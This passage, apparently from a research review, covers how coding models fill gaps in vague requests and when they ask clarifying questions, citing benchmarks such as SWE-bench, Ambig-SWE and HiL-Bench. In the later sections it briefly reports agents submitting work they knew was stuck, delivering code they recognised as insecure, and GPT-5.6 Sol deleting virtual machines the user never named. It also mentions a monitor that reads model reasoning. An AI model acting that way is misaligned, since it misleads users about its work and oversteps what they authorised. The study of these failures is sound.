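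Under this formula, two programs with equal rewards keep their original proportions. The programs would earn equal rewards if the tests for the refund function checked only that a refund exists. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the model collapses toward a single outcome even then, because maximizing the expected reward of finished answers is enough to cause it. An answer that the model already gives more often also collects rewards more often, which can make it even more frequent.

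Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models to favour one side in everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to put the family or the individual first. In supervised training, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even if they had previously leaned the other way. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. If the same happened with code, a model might implement one policy even when the owner had specified the other. But the experiment concerned cultural values, and the researchers made the training one-sided on purpose.

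For code, the best evidence comes from the Olmo 3 models, whose developers published versions from every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had 13 of these models answer each prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 kinds of task, the two fully post-trained models kept 38% and 34% of the original model's variety. Models whose only post-training was reinforcement learning kept 93%. Among these, the model rewarded for code that passes tests kept less variety than the one rewarded for following instructions.

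On programming tasks, though, much of the lost variety was wrong answers. After Karouzos and colleagues removed the incorrect programs from the comparison, 38% of the narrowing remained on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. Losing the incorrect programs could still matter, because these collections accept only one behaviour per task, and some of the programs marked wrong may have been other reasonable readings of the task.

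Karouzos and colleagues also tested models on a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. Taking the majority of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models converged on the misconception.

### Whether the most common code wins

The model may pick whichever reading was most frequent in its training data, but this is an inference from indirect evidence.

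Language models are more likely to recall facts that appear more often in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in a model's training text and the model's likelihood of recalling it. But a factual question has one right answer, so this result doesn't show how a model chooses between two acceptable programs.

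*Echo Chamber* (2025) comes closer to a causal test. The researchers trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical texts, then applied reinforcement learning, which amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others. This shows that a model's dominant pattern can come from its training data, though not that the most frequent pattern always becomes dominant.

When programming, models fall back on popular tools. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to solve Python tasks without saying which library to use. All eight used the same three libraries most, led by the numerical library NumPy. The models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. When asked to start a web server project, they used Flask, which dates from 2010, in 88% of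 answers and its fast-growing rival FastAPI in 9%.

The researchers also described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. When asked to name the best language for each project, the models chose the one they mostly used in only seven of the 40 cases, so a default can evidently persist in code even if the same model would advise against it.

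Twist and colleagues suspect that models favor Python because of their training data, but they note that Python has not historically been the most used language on GitHub, so a model that simply mirrored public code should write less of it. They suggest that developers may include extra Python in the training data or encourage it in post-training. In either case, how often a pattern appears in the world's code would be a poor guide to what the model writes by default.

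There is also a rival explanation, which is that models choose the simplest code that does the job. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, had four coding agents, including one running GPT-6 Sol, add a function to a small web application. They tested six choices that the task left open. One was whether to send an identification number as a number or as text:

```python
return {"id": task.id}         # sends 1
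return {"id": str(task.id)}    # sends "1"
```

With no similar code in the project to imitate, the agents, which came from two competing companies, made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs across the six questions. This suggests that the newer models are no less uniform than the older ones Richter and Papadakis tested, at least on small matters of design.

Zhu and colleagues observe that all six defaults are the most direct way to write the code. Sending the number as it is takes no conversion, while the alternative adds a step the task doesn't call for. The direct version may also be the most common one in public code, so a model could write it for either reason. Likewise, a model that always writes program A for the refund function might be following either the majority of shops or the shortest path. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need choices in which the common version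 is longer, or models trained on data mixtures they control.

These defaults are easy to override. When all the existing functions in the project did the opposite, the agents followed the project in 359 of 360 runs. When the user wanted the opposite of what all the existing code did, a written rule with a statement that it takes priority succeeded in 59 of 60 runs, compared with none of 60 without it. That is a much better result than Dierking and colleagues' experiment would suggest.

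The same influence appears in real projects. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed on GitHub and found 3,988 different external libraries in them. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to a project, so the agents were mostly using libraries that the projects' developers had already chosen. The variety therefore reflects the projects more than the agents' own preferences, and is consistent with the narrow choices in the earlier study.

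### When a vaguer description gives better code

If models fill gaps with a fixed guess, one would expect every deleted detail to do some harm. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, found exceptions. They altered the descriptions of the HumanEval tasks and of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and tested ten models. The average change in pass@1, in percentage points, was:

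| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Richter and Papadakis took their altered HumanEval and LiveCodeBench descriptions from this work, so the weak effects on LiveCodeBench in the two papers are not independent findings. Akli and colleagues found that the effect was weak because gains offset most of the losses. With vaguer words, the average model failed 43 LiveCodeBench problems it had previously solved, but solved 41 it had previously failed. With a requirement deleted, it lost 39 problems and gained 29. On HumanEval, where a description is often a single sentence, the average model lost 24 tasks and gained fewer than five when a requirement was deleted.

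One of the gains came from a problem about cities connected by roads. The task is to find the shortest trip that visits every city, starting and ending anywhere. Suppose a central city has roads of length 2, 3 and 4 to three others, for a total of 9. Walking every road in both directions would take 18. But the traveller doesn't have to return, so the longest route between any two cities (3 + 4 = 7) needs walking only once, and the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. The original description also stated that no road is longer than 10⁹. With that line, a model subtracted the wrong quantity:

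```python
# With the limit on road lengths in the description
answer = 2 * total - longest_road      # 18 - 4 = 14, wrong

# Without it
answer = 2 * total - longest_route     # 18 - 7 = 11, correct
```

Akli and colleagues think that the limit, together with a warning about very large numbers, led the model to associate the task with a different problem and its standard solution. In another case, the description was about exchanging several countries' currencies. The model worked through the exchanges backwards and got 3 instead of 5. When "currency" was replaced with "resource" and "countries" with "entities", it worked forwards and got the right answer.

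They classified 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a requirement was deleted. In 19 of them, the deleted line seemed to have suggested an unsuitable algorithm. In 21, the model had already used the right algorithm, but the line had apparently led it to read its input in the wrong format.

These explanations are plausible but unproven, as Akli and colleagues acknowledge. Any change to a prompt can, by chance, lead a model to write a correct program where it had written a wrong one. Their main argument against chance is that some problems improved in several models. With vaguer wording, 69 problems improved in at least two of the ten models, and with a requirement deleted, 27 did. But if each model's gains were spread randomly over the 1,055 problems, the expected numbers would be about 58 and 31. The agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that particular words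 caused the wrong programs.

Renaming functions gives somewhat better evidence that models react to familiar wording. When Akli and colleagues rephrased the HumanEval descriptions but kept the function names, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose by 0.6 points. When they also replaced the names with vaguer ones, it fell by 7.3 points. HumanEval is old and widely copied, so a familiar name may help a model recall a solution. The vaguer names may also have lowered the score because they describe the task less precisely, as `place_between` does compared with `intersperse`.

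In every case that improved, the description still specified what the user wanted. The limit on road lengths doesn't affect which trip is shortest, and renaming a currency exchange doesn't change the calculation. The shop owner could probably delete "an order has at most 500 items" from the request without harm, and the code might even improve. But if the owner deleted "refund only what hasn't shipped", programs A and B would both fit the request, and the model would probably write the same one every time.

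## Repository tasks with missing details, and what asking achieves

A model working in a repository should need to guess less, because the existing code, tests and documentation contain many details that a one-line description leaves out. The best-known repository tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project as it was before the developers addressed that issue, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch counts as correct if it passes the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. OpenAI hired 93 developers to remove tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests, which left the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

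### Patches that pass the tests but behave differently

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three agent systems wrote for SWE-bench Verified and that passed its tests. They first ran every test in each project, including those in files the benchmark ignores, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

They then built PatchDiff, a tool in which a language model writes tests that either the agent's patch or the developers' patch passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 260 patches, or 29.6%. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand:

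- 22 were wrong.
- 4 were correct.
- 51 were undecidable, because nothing in the issue or the repository settled which behaviour was right.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy refused to create the point (1, 2) and complained about imaginary coordinates, although there were none. The two patches amount to this:

```python
# Agent: keep the faulty check, but skip it when evaluation is off
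if evaluate and any(seems_imaginary(c) for c in coords):
    reject(coords)

# Developers: repair the check itself
if any(is_imaginary(c) for c in coords):
    reject(coords)
```

The agent's version stops the false alarm, but it also accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary. Half of the 22 wrong patches damaged existing behaviour in this way. Keeping the check working is a general requirement, even though it wasn't written in the issue, because hardly any user would want to lose the check.

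The undecidable patches are closer to the refund problem. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure crashed because Python couldn't store the canvas, the object the figure is drawn on. The agent's patch discards the canvas, so a reloaded figure has none. The developers' patch keeps the canvas accessible after reloading. The only request in the issue is to stop the crash, and both patches do that.

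Wang and colleagues estimate from their sample that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. By the same calculation, about 20% differ from the developers' version in a way that nobody can judge as right or wrong from the issue, even though people had screened the collection for clear descriptions. Those patches may still suit the project's users, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

Only 5% of the 77 differences arose because the agent had left out a change that the developers had made. In 27%, the agent had changed something the developers hadn't touched, and in 47%, both had made the same change in different ways. Agents also miss the intended behaviour by doing too much. Eight of the 22 wrong patches failed because of a faulty extra change.

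Tests can also be unfair to agents, as some of the security tests in SusVibes were. OpenAI warns that tests taken from accepted changes can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution.

### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they know things about the project that aren't in the issue or the tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

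That figure is already adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

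Some rejections were about the code's quality rather than its behaviour. The maintainers chose between three main reasons: the patch didn't solve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Many rejections were for basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

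The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them, and their only problem was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. A rejection rate of one half therefore overstates how often passing patches do the wrong thing, probably by more for the later models.

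Fussiness about minor flaws doesn't explain the whole gap either. METR also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

METR stresses that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. If a maintainer could have explained what the model had misunderstood, the same model might have produced an acceptable patch. The review also included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

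### Asking a user who knows the full issue

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE* (first titled *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*), measured what an agent gains by asking. They gave six models the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified in three settings:

1. **Full:** the agent receives the complete issue.
2. **Hidden:** the agent receives a summary by GPT-4o, which had instructions to leave out the details needed for a solution.
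3. **Interaction:** the agent receives the same summary and can question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, who knows the complete issue and which files need changing.

In the third setting, the prompt told the agent that the user knew details it had not been given, and to ask for them in at most three exchanges. Asking raised every model's success rate, by up to 74% in relative terms, but every model still did worse than with the complete issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

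When they could ask questions, Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8%. Sonnet 4's reported rate is 41.8% in one place in the paper, but the breakdown of results implies about 62%. The higher figure is more plausible, because the lower one would mean Sonnet 4 did worse on full issues than the older Sonnet 3.5.

The models also differed in what they asked. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked roughly four questions per issue, mostly about what the program should do. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some that it could have answered by reading the code. Deepseek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know, and Llama 3.1 asked vague questions, such as whether there were any workarounds.

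Users don't normally order an agent to ask questions, so a second experiment tested whether the models noticed for themselves that something was missing. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, at random, and was free to ask or not. A neutral prompt told it to ask if anything was unclear, while a strongly worded one said that its success depended on asking. A question is "missed" here if the agent had only the summary and didn't ask, and "needless" if it had the full issue and asked anyway:

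| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The stronger prompt changed how often most models asked questions, but it didn't make them much better at telling when to ask. Llama 3.1 asked almost every time, and Qwen 3 Coder never did. Only Sonnet 4 asked more often when it needed to and also asked fewer needless questions.

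Real requests are probably harder to judge. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague issues contain more code, error messages and other concrete details than their summaries do. A missing refund policy is harder to notice in two pages of careful instructions than in a two-line summary. The simulated user may also be more cooperative than a real one. On the other hand, the models may have seen some of these old issues in training, which would raise their scores in the Hidden setting and make asking look less useful than it is.

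### Gaps that appear during the work

Newer agents do no better at asking when the gaps are less obvious. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people remove or obscure three to five facts in each of 150 repository tasks and 150 database questions. One repository task no longer specified what a parser should return when it fails. One database question was about "quick pit stops" but didn't define "quick". The agent could call `ask_human`, which returned the missing fact if the agent's question was about it and otherwise only "irrelevant question".

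These are the results for the repository tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

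The fall in solved tasks makes agents look worse at finding missing facts than they are, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without those facts, and an agent has to find all of them to succeed. An agent that noticed each of four missing facts 60% of the time, independently, would find all four only 13% of the time. The share of missing facts found is more informative, and it never exceeded 37% on repository tasks.

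On the database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps and solved 39.3% of the tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that repository work relies more on general engineering practice, which the models have learned well, so they fill each gap with a common pattern without detecting it. An undefined business term in a database question is easier to recognise as a gap. If they are right, what a model has learned about meeting general requirements also makes it more likely to overlook project-specific ones. But the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

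Many gaps weren't visible at the start. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database questions when it could look at the database, but 11% when it had only the text of the questions. A tool that asks all its questions after only reading the request would therefore miss most of the gaps.

Models sometimes notice a problem but don't act on it. Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway, in 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues class as its alignment failures. The agents in Deng and colleagues' experiment also recognised some security risks but still delivered the insecure code.

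*CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods which let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. It introduces a method that searches broadly for possible questions, then keeps only those that pass a check. This method struck the best balance between missed and needless questions of the four compared, in tests with agents running GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and two other models and a limit of five questions per task.

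### Asking when the programs disagree

ClarifyGPT, which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't rely on the model's opinion of the request. It writes several programs, groups them by behaviour, and asks a question only if there is more than one group:

```python
def clarify(request, user, k):
    while True:
        programs = [model(request) for _ in range(k)]
        groups = group_by_behaviour(programs)
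        if len(groups) == 1:
            return programs[0]                 # all agree: ask nothing
        question = ask_about_difference(groups)
        request += question + user.answer(question)
```

For the refund function, the model might write program A, which refunds everything, and program B, which refunds only unshipped goods. Running both on the kettle-and-lamp order gives refunds of $110 and $60. Because the results differ, the model can ask the owner whether to refund shipped goods. The owner can answer without reading any code.

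Richter and Papadakis simulated this procedure with GPT-4.1-mini and a second language model that played the user and knew the intended program. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the success rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after the first round of questions and to 51.3% after about four. That is still 24.5 points below the 75.8% that the model achieved with the original descriptions. Out of 100 ambiguous tasks, the published figures imply that:

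- 51 end in a correct program.
- 23 end in a wrong program without a single question.
- 26 end in a wrong program after at least one question.

The 23 are cases of semantic collapse, in which all the samples share the same wrong reading. The samples form only one group, so `clarify` returns a program from it without asking a question. If the model writes program A ten times out of ten, `clarify` has no program B to compare it with, and the owner has no chance to mention shipped goods.

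The other 26 show a related weakness, because each question comes from a difference between programs the model has already written. Suppose all ten programs refund the full amount, but some raise an error for an order with no items while others return 0. The owner would receive a question about empty orders. After the answer, all the new programs would handle empty orders correctly but still apply the wrong refund policy.

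Asking worked much better on HumanEval, where success rose from 71.4% to 82.9%, within 1.2 points of the result for the original descriptions. The worked examples in those tasks had already ruled out many wrong readings. On MBPP tasks with contradictory descriptions, success rose only from 11.2% to 13.8%.

### One approved test

TiCoder, by Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, asks the user about examples instead. As Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe this approach, the system generates tests, the user confirms which of them match the intended behaviour, and the answers guide the choice of program. For the shop, one such test might be:

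```python
def test_partly_shipped_order():
    order = Order(total_paid=110)                # includes $10 for shipping
    items = [Item(price=40, shipped=True),       # kettle
             Item(price=60, shipped=False)]      # lamp
    assert refund_amount(order, items) == 60
```

A single answer from the owner decides between the two programs. If the owner approves the test, program A fails it and program B passes. If the owner rejects the test because the customer should get $110 back, program B is wrong.

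This can work even if the model has written program A every time, because a test doesn't require two programs that behave differently. But something has to prompt the model to test a partly shipped order. A model that leaves shipped goods out of the function may also leave them out of the tests.

One test also leaves other questions open. A program C could work like B but also refund the shipping fee if nothing has shipped. B and C both refund $60 for the order above. If the customer cancels before anything ships, B refunds $100 and C refunds $110, so the owner would need to approve a second test to choose between them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that such methods can burden users.

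### Repairing the description without the user

Two other methods try to improve the request without asking anyone. SpecFix, as Xu and colleagues describe it, generates several programs for the same request, compares their outputs, and rewrites the request to allow fewer interpretations. Like ClarifyGPT, it can't detect an ambiguity when all the programs produce the same outputs. When the outputs differ, the rewritten request still contains no new information from the owner. SpecFix could turn "get a refund" into "get back the full amount paid", which is clear but wrong for a shop that wants program B.

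BeSpec, Xu and colleagues' own method, has the model break the request into numbered clauses and predict properties that a correct program should have. It then writes candidate programs, runs them on test inputs and looks for conflicts with the predictions. If an unclear or missing clause caused a conflict, BeSpec rewrites that clause and generates new programs.

Their main example is a puzzle about erasing a list of numbers. A player may erase the number at position *i* if it is not divisible by *i* + 1, and the question is whether the whole list can go. For the list [1, 3], the player can erase the 1, because it isn't divisible by 2. What happens next depends on a rule that the puzzle doesn't spell out:

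- If the 3 moves up to position 1, the divisor is 2, so the player can erase it and the answer is yes.
- If the 3 stays at position 2, the divisor is 3, so it has to remain and the answer is no.

BeSpec predicts that the numbers move up, finds programs that behave otherwise, and adds the missing rule to the description.

To decide whether a disputed prediction is a requirement, BeSpec first checks it against any examples that came with the task. The two that the paper quotes, [1, 2, 3] and [7, 7], don't help, because the answer is yes under both rules. BeSpec then checks whether the programs that pass all the examples agree. Finally, it has a language model judge the dispute from the original text.

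That is reasonable for a puzzle, where convention favours one reading. On four collections of programming problems, BeSpec solved between 9% and 24% more tasks, in relative terms, than the best of nine competing methods, depending on the model. But the model can't work out from convention what this shop's owner wants. If BeSpec had predicted that shipped goods should not be refunded, it could detect that all its programs refund them. But the same model that wrote the programs makes the prediction from the same sentence, so the prediction may well contain the same assumption.

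### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asked about everything would be tiresome to use, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 test for needless confirmation requests counts them as a way of avoiding the task. A request is needless only if the agent could already act and no policy or ambiguity requires it to wait, so a question about the refund policy wouldn't count. The test measures whether a monitoring system can recognise this behaviour from the model's reasoning, not how often GPT-5.6 asks needlessly.

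A simple rule weighs the two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

*p* · *L* > *c*.

With invented numbers and an interruption that costs the user $2:

| Open question | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost if wrong | Expected loss | Ask? |
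|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund shipped goods or not | 40% | $500 | $200 | Yes |
| Wording of a button | 50% | $1 | $0.50 | No |
| Which of two similar databases to delete | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | Yes |

The agent should choose without asking only for the button, where it is least certain, and should ask about the database even though it is nearly certain. A rule based only on uncertainty would get both wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt of that kind, in which the agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and must ask once the rating reaches a fixed threshold. But the prompt also tells the agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any of the options, which partly accounts for the consequences.

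Estimating *p* is harder. ClarifyGPT in effect treats it as zero whenever all the programs agree. If 40% of shop owners want program B and the model always writes program A, *p* is actually 0.4, but ClarifyGPT still generates no clarifying question.

Training can teach an agent a better policy for asking questions. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward equal to the fraction of all gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a successful question adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the total reward, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of success exceeds 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.55), or about 15%.

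After this training, the model found more gaps, asked relevant questions more often and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on repository tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than which facts tend to be missing in one kind of task. However, there were only 30 test tasks of each kind. The reward also treats all gaps as equally important. This suits HiL-Bench, where any gap prevents success, but it doesn't train a model to be more careful about a deletion than about a default value.

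Another way to estimate the risk is to look for evidence behind the action. ProvenanceGuard, a method by She and colleagues for agents that use tools, checks before each action whether the choice of tool, the values given to it and the interpretation of the request all follow from what the user wrote or the agent has since learned. Such a check should have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from deleting virtual machines that the user hadn't named. Compared with having a language model judge each action, ProvenanceGuard reduced errors on misaligned actions from 44.3% to 2.1% in one collection of tasks and from 32.4% to 18.7% in another. It also interrupted only 13.0% of the tasks that were going well, compared with 31.2%.

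Code is harder to check in this way. The shop owner's request gives no basis for `return order.total_paid`, the function's variable names, or the order of its database queries, so the agent has to work out which of these choices the owner would care about.

When a choice is minor and reversible, the agent can guess and report what it chose, for example "Cancelled orders receive a full refund, including items that have already shipped." The owner can correct that sentence in a few seconds and isn't interrupted during the work. The agent should ask before deleting data or sending money, and a written policy can require this however confident the agent is. OpenAI trains its models to follow such policies when they operate a computer, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 on confirming financial transactions.
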